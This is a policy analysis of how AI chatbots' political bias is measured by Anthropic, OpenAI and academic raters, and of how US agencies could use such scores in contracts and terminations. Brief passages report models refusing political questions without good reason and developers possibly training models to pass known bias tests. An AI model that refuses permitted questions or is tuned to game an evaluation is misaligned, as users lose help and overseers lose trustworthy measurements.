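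Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results from 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The test includes argumentative essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful and well argued (even-handedness), whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
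|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | Not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | Not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic tested its own models and used one of its own models as the grader, which is a clear conflict of interest. However, two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, though Anthropic treats the top four scores as roughly equal. The company also published its questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their usual system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. The lack of a system prompt may have lowered GPT-5's score, though Gemini scored highest without one.

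To check the grading, Anthropic had other models score some of the same answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said the issue was complicated but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude, following the same instructions, marked such pairs as failures. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader treats evasive answers.

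Later Claude models score about as well or better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness without a system prompt. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 94.9 percent. Refusals fell from 5.1 percent to 2.1 percent. Most of the improvement in even-handedness came from humorous stories that argue a political position and from requests to persuade the user.

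Comparisons over time need care. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it changed how it handled answers in unusual formats, and the scores of unchanged older models shifted slightly. All three models in that comparison were also more even-handed when they reasoned at length before answering, whereas in 2025 the company had found no significant benefit from this. The questions have been public since November 2025, so any developer can now use them to prepare its models.

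The even-handedness score also doesn't show which party a model favors. If a model fails 5 percent of the pairs, it scores 95 percent whether the failures all favor Democrats or divide equally between the parties. An agency would have to look at the individual pairs to tell the difference. The test also gives each topic equal weight. It covers only single replies, so it would miss a slant that developed over a longer conversation.

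### Realistic conversations scored by a model

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to measure bias in answers to the kinds of questions people ask ChatGPT. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version includes the claim "Our country is being invaded" and asks why the army isn't protecting the border.

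GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully than the other when the user hasn't asked for that;
- refusing a political question without good reason.

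Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models' scores were about 30 percent lower. OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, where liberal wording biased answers more than conservative wording did. The most common faults were stating opinions, covering one side more fully and amplifying the user's language.

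These scores are hard to interpret on their own. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, so zero isn't a realistic target. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were political, the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 1 percent of political answers.

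Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines bias. That is a little harsh, since the five faults amount to a working definition. But they mostly describe bad manners in a political conversation and don't show whether the model favors a party. A model that volunteered left-wing and right-wing opinions equally often would score badly, while one that politely gave every user the same subtly slanted facts might score well.

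OpenAI tested its own models with its own grader and did not publish comparisons with competitors. The test also excluded answers that rely on web search, so it could miss bias in an agency chatbot that retrieves documents.

### Ratings by people of both parties

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had Americans judge the models' answers. A participant might, for example, read two models' answers to whether the government should ban assault weapons, without learning which models wrote them, and judge how far each answer favored one party. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 political topics.

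Both Democrats and Republicans judged nearly all the models to be significantly biased toward Democratic views. The Democrats' ratings are more persuasive, because Republicans might be expected to say this about technology companies. Participants saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning.

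When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, participants perceived less of a left lean, especially Republicans, and were more satisfied with the answers.

People may perceive slant in an accurate answer. A reader who believes that recent warming is natural may rate a correct answer about its cause as biased, and a model could improve its rating by being vaguer. Agencies still have reason to care about perception, because people who distrust a government chatbot are less likely to use it. But a participant who rates a single answer can't see what the model would have told someone else, so this method is poor at detecting unequal treatment of users.

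### Agreement on direction, disagreement on rank

Questionnaires, survey comparisons, IssueBench and readers from both parties all point to a left lean in AI models by American standards. Tests from 2026 mostly show the same lean. According to KTRH's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026), The Washington Post asked several major models about divisive political issues, and they consistently favored arguments from the left. The main scores from Anthropic and OpenAI neither support nor contradict this finding, because they measure the amount of bias, not its direction.

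The tests agree much less about which models are the most biased.

| Models | Political Compass Test, Törnberg and Schimmel (−2 is furthest left) | Even-handedness, Anthropic, 2025 | Readers' ratings, Polarization Research Lab | Swedish writing tasks, Chalmers University of Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.42, nearest the center | 66%, lowest | Not singled out | Not tested |
| Gemini | −1.23, tied for furthest left | 97%, highest | Most neutral | Near the middle |
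| OpenAI's GPT | −1.10 to −1.18 | 89% | Most slanted | Mostly neutral texts |
| Claude | −1.10 to −1.18 | 94% to 95% | Not singled out | Near the middle |
| Grok | Not tested | 96% | Not singled out | Clear outlier |

Llama 4 Maverick was closest to the center on the questionnaire but by far the least even-handed with paired prompts. Its choices among fixed answers were fairly moderate, but its essays for opposing sides were often unequal in quality, or one of them avoided the task. Gemini's questionnaire answers, by contrast, were as far left as any model's, but it wrote equally well for both sides and struck readers as neutral. The questionnaire tested Gemini Flash and the paired prompts tested Gemini Pro, which may account for some of the difference between Gemini's results.

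Grok was almost perfectly even-handed in November 2025 and stood out in Sweden a year later. xAI may have changed the model in between. A model could also write good essays for both sides on request but still lean to one side when it chooses its own position.

OpenAI's models were the most slanted in the American ratings but mostly neutral in the Swedish study. The company released new models between the two studies, which also used very different standards, American readers' judgments in one and Swedish party platforms in the other. For most of these models, a vendor and its critics could each find a respectable test to support their case.

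Models may also differ more in their political responses than they used to. Röttger and colleagues found that the eight models they tested in 2024 wrote about nearly every issue in almost the same way. The main exceptions concerned Chinese politics, where Alibaba's Qwen was much more favorable toward China's political system. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) describes a comparison in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya handled political questions very differently, some with a clearer partisan slant than others. An agency therefore can't assume that one developer's results apply to another's model.

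### Refusals, topics and graders

Test results differ partly because the methods treat refusals differently. A model that answers every political question by saying it has no opinion gives no usable result on the Political Compass Test unless the tester forces a choice. IssueBench has a separate label for refusals, OpenAI counts unjustified ones as bias, and Anthropic reports them separately but also expects helpful answers to both prompts in a pair. The same cautious model could therefore be rated untestable, neutral or biased, depending on the method. This matters especially for government chatbots, because many agencies would prefer that theirs avoid political arguments.

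The choice of topics matters almost as much. OpenAI drew many of its topics from the platforms of the major American parties, while IssueBench's came from what users had asked about. A test with many questions about race and gender may give a different result from one that concentrates on trade and taxes, and nobody has established the right mixture. A test of the Energy chatbot would need questions about pipelines, nuclear power and electricity prices, which make up a small part of any general test.

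The questionnaire study in 14 languages found that language can also change a result. OpenAI's detailed test covered American English, and the company said its early results elsewhere were similar but gave no figures. An agency that serves Spanish speakers should test its chatbot in Spanish.

Most large tests now use a language model to grade answers because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. These graders may fail to recognize some political slants. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked models to classify news articles by political slant. The models often labeled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left articles but only 2.0 percent of far-right ones.

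A grader with these habits would rate balanced answers as further left than they are and overlook extreme right-wing content. The problem is most serious when the grader places a text on a left-right scale, as the judges did in the Princeton experiment. It's probably less serious in a paired-prompt test, where the grader only judges whether two answers are equally good, though the grader could still rate one side's arguments as more convincing. High agreement between two graders doesn't rule out this bias, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

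### What a lean leaves unexplained

None of these tests can show why a model leans politically. Suppose a model writes an essay in favor of reducing carbon emissions. Its developer may have rewarded that view in post-training, most of its source texts may express it, or the model may be following climate science. The essay would look the same in each case. The survey experiment adds another possibility, that the model partly tailored its answers to please a presumed academic.

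Röttger and colleagues suggest that some partisan results may be side effects of aims that most people accept. A developer that trains its model to encourage fairness and kindness may end up with one that supports same-sex marriage, without anyone at the company intending to side with Democrats. They cite a 2024 study by Suyash Fulay and colleagues that found that models trained to be truthful tended to lean left. If that result holds for current models, a developer could move away from the order's neutrality principle by pursuing its truth-seeking principle. Röttger and colleagues could not rule out any of these explanations for their own results.

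Researchers could narrow down the cause of a political lean by testing a model before and after post-training. A lean that appeared only afterward would suggest that the developer's choices caused it, but wouldn't by itself prove the intent that the order prohibits.

A tester can check whether the facts explain a model's political lean by separating questions that evidence can answer from those that depend on values, and scoring each group separately. The models' opposition to the death penalty, for example, was much stronger than that of Democratic voters. Evidence about deterrence and wrongful convictions is relevant, but it can't settle whether the state should ever execute a murderer, so accuracy alone doesn't account for the models' position.

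## Whether a bias score can support a decision to reject or end a contract

An agency can act on a model's political lean without knowing what caused it. Under GSA's October clause, the government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it may stop using a model at any time. But to end a contract for cause, it has to show that the vendor broke the contract. A bias score that justifies a closer look at a model may be much too weak to show a breach.

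### Ways to drop a vendor

Agencies can reject or stop using a model without proving that it is biased. During a competition, officials can rate an offer lower because of a poor test result if the solicitation listed such results among its criteria. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which checks whether the agency followed its own criteria and judged reasonably but doesn't redo the comparison. After the award, the agency can suspend use, let the contract lapse, or terminate it "for convenience". Federal contracts routinely include a termination for convenience clause, under which the government can end the contract even if the vendor has done nothing wrong, but must pay for the work done so far.

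Termination for cause has harsher consequences. The government records it in a database that other contracting officers consult, and the vendor may have to pay the cost of decommissioning its model. The vendor can appeal to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, where the government must prove that the termination was justified. If the government can't, the termination normally becomes a termination for convenience.

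GSA's March draft made a contractor that broke the Unbiased AI Principles liable for "reasonable decommissioning costs" without an upper limit. Under the June draft, the contracting officer would set a cap in advance as a percentage of the contract's value, as Jenner & Block noted. That draft also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before a termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The October version caps decommissioning costs at 25 percent of the affected order, so a vendor with a $2 million order would owe at most $500,000.

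The wording of a contractor's duty determines how much a bias score can prove. A low score is evidence about a model's answers, so it proves little about whether a GSA contractor made reasonable efforts. It comes much closer to proving a breach of the Energy Department's guarantee of even-handed default answers.

### What "material to payment" means for a vendor

OMB told agencies to label their disclosure requirements as material to eligibility and payment. "Material" is also a term in the False Claims Act, under which a violator can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. GSA's 25 percent cap covers removal costs, so it would not limit this liability.

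In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid for counseling by unlicensed and poorly supervised staff. The Supreme Court held unanimously that calling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material, so the label alone does not make a vendor liable. Courts also consider whether the violation would probably have changed the government's decision to pay. If officials know about a violation and keep paying in full, that is very strong evidence that the violation was immaterial.

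If a vendor honestly reports a mediocre bias score and the agency buys the model anyway, a False Claims Act case over that score would be very weak, because the agency knew the score when it bought the model. A vendor that deletes the prompts its model failed and reports the improved score faces a serious risk of liability. It has made a false statement in a document that the contract labels material, and the agency may well have relied on it.

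The act also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not honest mistakes. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), pharmacies accused of overcharging argued that their duty to report "usual and customary" prices was ambiguous. The Supreme Court held that liability depends on what a company actually believed about its claims. A vendor that believes its model breaks the neutrality rule therefore can't defend itself by arguing that "neutral" is vague. A vendor whose model scores well on one respectable test and poorly on another has a fair argument that it did not know its statement was false.

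A promise of neutrality may also be too subjective to be false. In *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that a hospice's claims were not false just because doctors reasonably disagreed about whether its patients were terminally ill. Other appeals courts have taken a broader view of falsity, so a vendor shouldn't rely on this argument.

The administration has already used the False Claims Act in its dispute over DEI programs. Trump's January 2025 order on those programs required contractors to agree that their compliance with antidiscrimination law was material under the act, and in May 2025 the Justice Department set up an initiative to bring such cases. Vendors have some reason to expect the administration to take a similar interest in their statements about political bias.

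### A pass mark of 95 percent

Vought's memorandum lists bias tests as optional, so the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* overstates it by describing it as an instruction to vendors to measure and disclose bias. But an agency could easily write a passing score into a contract.

Suppose an agency requires a model to treat both sides equally in 95 percent of paired prompts. The agency runs 500 pairs and the model passes 475, exactly 95 percent. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or just under one percentage point. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 1.9 points, so the model's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 93.1 to 96.9 percent.

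Pairs on the same topic usually aren't independent. A model that writes a weak essay against gun control will probably also write a weak speech against it, so the second failure adds little information. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per topic and ρ is the correlation between results on the same topic. If the 500 pairs cover 50 topics with 10 pairs each, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The test provides about as much information as 179 independent pairs, and the margin of error grows by a factor of √2.8, to about 3.2 points.

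With that margin, the pass mark can't reliably distinguish a model whose true rate is 94 percent from one at 96 percent. The worse model would pass about 31 percent of the time, and the better one would fail about 23 percent of the time. The right to test "at any time" increases the risk of failing the better model. If an agency ran four such tests a year on fresh topics, that model would have nearly a two-in-three chance of failing at least one.

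Adding prompts on the same 50 topics hardly reduces the margin. Even with unlimited prompts, it would stay at about 2.7 points, because the agency would still be generalizing from only 50 topics. Spreading the 500 pairs over 500 topics would bring the margin back to 1.9 points. Reducing it to one point would take about 1,800 independent pairs.

An agency could instead name its 50 topics in the contract as the only ones it cares about. Because it would no longer be generalizing to new topics, the margin for 500 pairs would fall to about 1.7 points. This approach suits a chatbot that only discusses energy programs much better than it suits a general assistant.

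The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and an agency should estimate it from its own results. The agency also has to decide who bears the remaining uncertainty. If it fails every model that scores below 95 percent, vendors bear most of it. If it wants a model with a true score of exactly 95 percent to have only a 2.5 percent chance of failing, it would have to lower the passing score to about 91.8 percent, and some worse models would then pass.

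### New graders, new models and new prompts

The margin of error covers only the choice of prompts, not errors by the model grader, which can be just as large. Suppose a model treats both sides equally in 96 percent of pairs, and the grader wrongly fails 3 percent of those pairs and wrongly passes a fifth of the rest. The reported score would average 93.9 percent, below the pass mark. Running more prompts would narrow the margin of error but leave that average unchanged.

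A change of grader can turn a pass into a failure even if the model stays the same. When Anthropic had GPT-5 check Claude's grading in 2025, the two agreed on 92 percent of the pairs. At that rate, they would disagree on 40 pairs in a test of 500. If Claude graded 30 of those as failures and GPT-5 graded only the other 10 as failures, the scores they gave would differ by four percentage points.

Graders and testing tools also get retired. According to Zava, two had a retirement date of November 30, 2026: a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that graded Anthropic's 2025 test, and OpenAI's Evals dashboard, which developers use to run tests. A vendor that wanted to challenge an old score might be unable to repeat the test that produced it.

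The score also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. The side-by-side trial period in GSA's clause helps, but Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access. An agency could end up relying on last year's score for a model its staff no longer use.

Results don't transfer well between agencies either. GSA may test the model as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users, but the agency may have written part of the system prompt. If officials tell a chatbot to present the administration's energy policy favorably, and it then fails a bias test, the vendor can reasonably blame the instructions. The vendor's case would be stronger if it had warned the officials in writing. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that a contractor must provide guidance and documentation when compliance depends on how someone configures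 the model. A fair test would run the same prompts with and without the agency's instructions.

### Secret tests and published tests

GSA's March draft classed the government's benchmarks, test data and methods as government data and put the government under no duty to disclose them. Officials could share the results with the contractor but didn't have to. Another paragraph barred contractors from using government data to train or improve a model. Read literally, this would have stopped a vendor from training on the prompts its model had failed, even if officials had handed them over to help.

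The June draft was somewhat fairer. According to Jenner & Block, the government could still test without warning and keep its methods secret, but it had to disclose them if it cited bias as its reason for acting against a contractor. Neither Will nor Zava mentions such a duty in describing the October clause. Before signing, a vendor should settle what it would get to see after a failed test.

Keeping a test secret stops developers from training their models for it, but this has a serious drawback because a vendor can't find errors in a test it hasn't seen. The agency might have counted a correct answer about climate change as biased, or used a grader that can't recognize a balanced essay.

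A vendor terminated for cause could still challenge a secret test on appeal. The government would have to prove that the termination was justified, and it could hardly do that without producing the test. But appeals are slow and expensive for a small reseller, and if an agency has only suspended a vendor's model, the vendor may have nothing to appeal.

An agency can get most of the benefit of both approaches by publishing the topics, grading instructions, pass mark and some sample questions, while keeping the live questions hidden. If a model failed, the agency could give the vendor the failed prompts and answers, have a different grader score the answers, and retire those questions. If a model did much better on the published samples than on hidden questions of similar difficulty, officials would have good reason to suspect that its developer had trained it for the test. This approach would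 also partly meet the demand Corynne McSherry of EFF made to Will for requirements that contractors and reasonably educated members of the public can understand.

### Who could run the tests

Neither vendors nor officials are ideal testers, because vendors want to pass and officials may want a particular vendor to fail. Zava advises buyers to keep control of the test cases and how the results are judged. That helps an agency avoid relying on a vendor's flattering results, but a hostile agency could still skew the test against a vendor.

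The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, has already measured political content in models. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump told it to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. That fall, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models it used for comparison.

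This is a useful precedent, but for an easier task. CAISI was looking for a foreign party's narratives and could check them against the facts. It also reported a fourfold difference, which a modest grading error would not erase. A test of neutrality between Republicans and Democrats has no comparable list of false statements to search for, and leading models often differ by only a few points. CAISI also answers to a cabinet secretary, so a vendor in a dispute with the administration might not trust its results.

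An outside evaluator that neither side can dismiss during the contract would be better. It could use graders from several developers and have people from both parties read the disputed answers. This would cost more than an automated run, but the readers would need to see only the few dozen pairs on which the graders disagreed.

The vendor also needs some protection when the fault lies with a developer it doesn't control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA for a safe harbor that would shield a contractor from liability if it broke the clause because a commercial developer refused to change its standard terms, disclose proprietary information or otherwise cooperate. A reseller whose written request for a correction was refused could then lose the contract but would not also have to pay for the removal.

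### What enforcement would look like from outside

The best-known removal of a model from federal use, Anthropic's in 2026, came after the company refused a contract term and had nothing to do with a bias score. Less publicized decisions based on a bias score would be hard to detect. An agency that prefers another bidder usually gives its reasons only to the companies that competed, and an agency that suspends a model under GSA's October clause need not allege a breach. A termination for cause would be easier to find, because the government publishes those records. The clause has been in force only since October 19, so agencies have had little time to test a model, find a fault and wait for a correction.

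### Decisions that a score can support

Scores are most reliable for comparing a model with its own earlier version. If the agency runs the same 500 pairs before and after an update, the difficulty of particular topics largely cancels out because each pair is compared with itself. Suppose 15 pairs that used to pass now fail, and 5 that used to fail now pass. The score has dropped by only two points, but a split that uneven would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, so the agency has good reason to ask the vendor what changed.

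Large gaps between models are also informative. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Llama 4 Maverick scored roughly 30 points below the leaders, a difference far beyond any plausible margin of error. An agency could reasonably prefer one of the leaders once it had checked how the grader treated evasive answers.

To show that a model favors one side, an agency should count how many of the failed pairs hurt each side. If 20 of 25 failures hurt conservatives, a model equally likely to fail either side would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 0.4 percent of the time. The evidence would be weaker if most of the failures came from one or two topics.

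| Decision | What the agency must show | What a bias score can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the vendor to explain a change | Nothing | Good evidence, if the same prompts and grader gave a clearly worse result |
| Prefer another bidder | That it applied the published criteria reasonably | Good evidence when the gap is large, little when it is a few points |
| Suspend use under GSA's clause | Nothing | A reason, though the agency needs none |
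| End a GSA contract for cause | That the contractor did not make reasonable efforts at accuracy | Little without records of what the contractor did |
| End an Energy contract for cause | That default answers favored or disfavored a viewpoint | Strong evidence only if the lean is large, consistent and present in default answers |
| Bring a False Claims Act case | A knowing falsehood that mattered to payment | Little, unless the vendor misreported the score |

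A narrow miss can't support the last three decisions on its own. The agency would at least need to repeat the test with new questions and a second grader, have people read the failures, and give the vendor time to respond. If it just wants a different model, it can end the contract for convenience and avoid the argument about statistics.

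## Whether federal terms change the models sold to the public

When an agency drops a model over politics, the decision affects one vendor and the people who used that agency's chatbot. Federal terms would affect far more people if developers changed the models they sell to everyone in response, an effect called spillover. Nobody has shown that this has happened. Most major chatbots still leaned left in tests a year after Trump signed the order, and developers had begun working on political bias well before it. But spillover is still possible, because no published study could detect a small change and tie it to federal buying, and developers have good reasons to keep one model for all their customers.

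### How a federal term could reach the public

A developer typically trains one main model and sells access to it to banks, schools, agencies and the public, so a change to the model's weights affects all of them. The White House order tells agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" its principles, which makes training relevant to a sale. GSA's October clause also mentions training, although the duty it imposes now concerns only accuracy. The easiest way for a developer to convince an agency of its effort will be to point to something it did to the main model.

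The behavior specification is another reason for developers to make the same choice. A developer that offers its published specification as evidence of neutrality can't easily follow a different one for the public. It would need two sets of grading instructions and would have to explain to reporters why federal employees get a more even-handed model than everyone else.

A second model also costs money to train, test and support, and the developer would have to repeat much of that work with each new release. Briefly's *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, which excerpts an article from The Verge, gives this expense as a reason to expect that changes made for the government "will likely trickle down" to public models. A second version made cheaply can also work badly. Gab, a conservative social media company, tuned its chatbot Arya to give right-wing answers. Brookings' *Is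 the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that when researchers asked Arya each of 80 quiz questions three times, its answers varied on 42.5 percent of the questions, and it sometimes garbled "strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly". A large developer would do better than Gab, but it would still have to maintain a second product.

Contractors can pass federal terms on to AI developers that never bid for federal work. The law firm Fox Rothschild warned in *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) that contractors might have to renegotiate their agreements with AI providers. A developer that receives the same request from dozens of resellers may prefer to change its standard product once. In October, GSA reduced this pressure by applying its clause to fewer subcontractors.

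Developers might also change their models before any contract requires it. A model now in training may be on sale when GSA finishes its formal rule, and no developer knows what that rule will require. Adopting the likely terms early would reduce the risk that the model fails to comply, and would be more attractive if the change also pleased commercial customers.

Federal terms can also affect public models less formally, through publicity. Outsiders can't usually test an agency's private chatbot, so they test the public one. MRC Free Speech America's *AI chatbots only one patriotic company fully embraces US* (March 2026) criticized several chatbots' answers about the United States and its military. Dan Schneider, a vice president of the conservative group, called on the government to end its contracts with any chatbot that puts "woke ideas before national security or truth". If officials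 listen to such campaigns, a developer has a reason to change its public model even when its government version fully complies.

### What could keep the change inside government

An agency's system prompt is the easiest way to meet federal terms without changing the model sold to the public. A prompt won't correct every political lean, but it may well be enough for a benefits chatbot with a narrow job.

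Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on the AI search engine Perplexity and draws on a handful of mostly conservative outlets. It still scored left of center on both quizzes that Brookings used. A customer that wanted strongly conservative answers would therefore need deeper changes than a new list of sources, but federal agencies are asking for something closer to restraint.

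Developers already run separate services for government, but the differences they advertise concern security and the work agencies do. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, which agencies can run in their own Microsoft cloud accounts. That protects the data without requiring a politically different model. Anthropic went further in June 2025 with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. It said these models refuse less often when handling classified material and are better at relevant languages and interpreting cybersecurity data. Claude Gov shows that a developer can maintain different behavior for one class of customer if the work is valuable enough. However, its main customers use the national security systems that the neutrality rules exempt.

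A civilian agency may not get a model so different from the public one. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude. A former federal AI official said in Route Fifty's article that the order could lead to separate classes of models for agencies and the public, but this was only a prediction.

GSA's March 2026 draft would have partly separated government models from public ones. Any customization that a contractor developed for the government, including a fine-tuned model, was for "the Government's exclusive use", and the contractor could not reuse it or benefit from it elsewhere without written permission. A developer that fine-tuned a neutral version for the Energy Department, for example, could not have sold that version to the public without such permission. The contractor would have kept its base model.

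But the same rule might have encouraged spillover. A developer couldn't have spread the cost of a custom model over other customers, but it would have owned any improvement it made independently to its base model and could have sold it. A developer planning to spend heavily on even-handedness would therefore have had a financial reason to do that work on the shared base model before signing a contract.

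The March draft also contained a better barrier, but GSA did not apply it to the neutrality paragraph, where it was needed. GSA wrote that its ban on discretionary refusals did not require a contractor to retrain a model or alter its weights. With the same assurance in the neutrality paragraph, vendors would have known that they could comply through a prompt, a filter or some other change limited to the government's service.

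### Little money, but some influence

Federal AI spending has grown very quickly. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* reports that agencies had committed $7.2 billion in the 2026 data, up from $675 million in an earlier Brookings study. The contracts could be worth $91.8 billion if agencies use every option. Even that is small beside worldwide AI spending of about $2.5 trillion in 2026, a figure implied by the Brookings forecast for 2027. The $7.2 billion in commitments is about 0.3 percent of the worldwide total, though the two figures don't cover quite the same things.

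Strict neutrality terms also don't apply to most of the federal money. According to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, the Defense Department holds $90.7 billion of the potential value, or 98.9 percent, and some of that is for national security systems, which are exempt. Civilian agencies account for only about $1.1 billion. Two industry codes, professional services and information, cover 98 percent of federal AI spending, so consultants and integrators probably receive much of the money before any of it reaches a model developer.

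GSA's OneGov program, which negotiates government-wide discounts, brings developers almost no direct revenue. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year of their chatbots for $1, and Google charged 47 cents. If all 441 federal agencies counted by Brookings had taken OpenAI's offer, the company would have collected $441. GSA is still signing such deals. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported one in October with discounts that run until September 30, 2028.

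Commercial customers pay AI developers far more than the federal government does. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's reached $14 billion in February 2026. Both have grown since. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with leading developers were worth up to $200 million each, which is 1 percent of $20 billion. If changing the shared model drove away more than 1 percent of OpenAI's other business, the company would lose more in a year than the whole agreement could bring in.

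A developer that wants a federal contract will compare the cost of a separate government version with the business it would lose by changing the model it sells to everyone. This comparison protects the public only from changes that customers dislike. Suppose a separate version costs $20 million a year and the government wants a model that volunteers fewer opinions, which commercial customers don't mind. The developer saves $20 million a year by changing the shared model, however small the contract is. Federal terms are therefore most likely to change the public model when the changes are mild and many customers would welcome them, and least likely when they would obviously tilt the model toward one party.

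Developers also have reasons to want contracts that earn them little. The government has committed $7.2 billion out of a possible $91.8 billion, which leaves room for much more work. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Morrow, 2026) quotes Gregory Dawson, who led the Brookings spending study, describing the government as still in "the experimental phase". Selling a chatbot for $1 gets federal employees used to the product before larger orders arrive. The government also controls export licenses, antitrust cases and much else that AI companies care about. Anthropic's experience in 2026 showed that a dispute over one contract can spread to other agencies and to private firms that work for the military.

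### What developers said about the order

Developers said little when Trump signed the order. OpenAI told reporters the next day that it was waiting for detailed guidance but believed its work on objectivity already made ChatGPT consistent with the order, according to *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, an Associated Press story published by WCCB Charlotte. Microsoft declined to comment. xAI pointed to its praise for Trump's wider AI plans but didn't explain how the order would affect Grok. Anthropic, Google and Meta did not immediately respond.

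OpenAI published its bias evaluation in October 2025, eleven weeks after the July 23 order. Edwards suggested that the timing "may not be coincidental". The suspicion is reasonable, but the timing is weak evidence for it. OpenAI gave user trust and its own Model Spec as its reasons and did not mention the order. It called the evaluation the result of a "months-long effort", so the work could have started before or after the order.

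OpenAI had been changing its position on political content before then. In January 2025 it removed a statement that models should be "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper but kept objectivity as a goal, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). The next month it revised the Model Spec to emphasize "intellectual freedom", a phrase quoted in heise online's *Model Specs*. Both changes came after Trump's election but before the order, so OpenAI may have been responding to the new political climate but not to the contract terms, which did not yet exist.

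Anthropic's history is similar. It began training Claude to be even-handed in early 2024, more than a year before the order. In late 2025, it added even-handedness instructions to the public Claude's system prompt and published its paired-prompt test. The test came out in November, when David Sacks was publicly accusing the company of promoting liberal ideology. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) put the test in the context of that pressure, but Fortune, which ran the article, later corrected its account of why and when the training began. In 2026, Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* gave the midterms and other elections as reasons for continuing the work.

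Anthropic's scores also kept improving after the government tried to expel it from federal work in early 2026. A company that cared about even-handedness only to win federal sales might have stopped working on it. But Anthropic was fighting in court to return, so it still had something to gain from looking neutral.

### Pressure from state officials and others

Federal purchasing was only one source of political pressure on developers in 2025. Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent his letters accusing chatbots of bias two weeks before Trump signed the order. He invoked state consumer protection law, so a developer worried about Missouri would have had to change its consumer product rather than make a separate federal version.

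Other officials wanted different things from the companies. Markey urged them to fight the order. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general from both parties wrote to major developers about chatbots that flatter users and encourage delusions. Their concern was safety, but reducing flattery could also improve a model's score on OpenAI's bias test, which penalizes amplifying a user's political stance.

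Because these demands overlapped, the timing of a change is weak evidence of its cause. If a public model became more cautious in early 2026, the cause might have been the order, Bailey's letters, worries about flattery, or customers who were tired of being lectured.

### Tests of public models before and after July 2025

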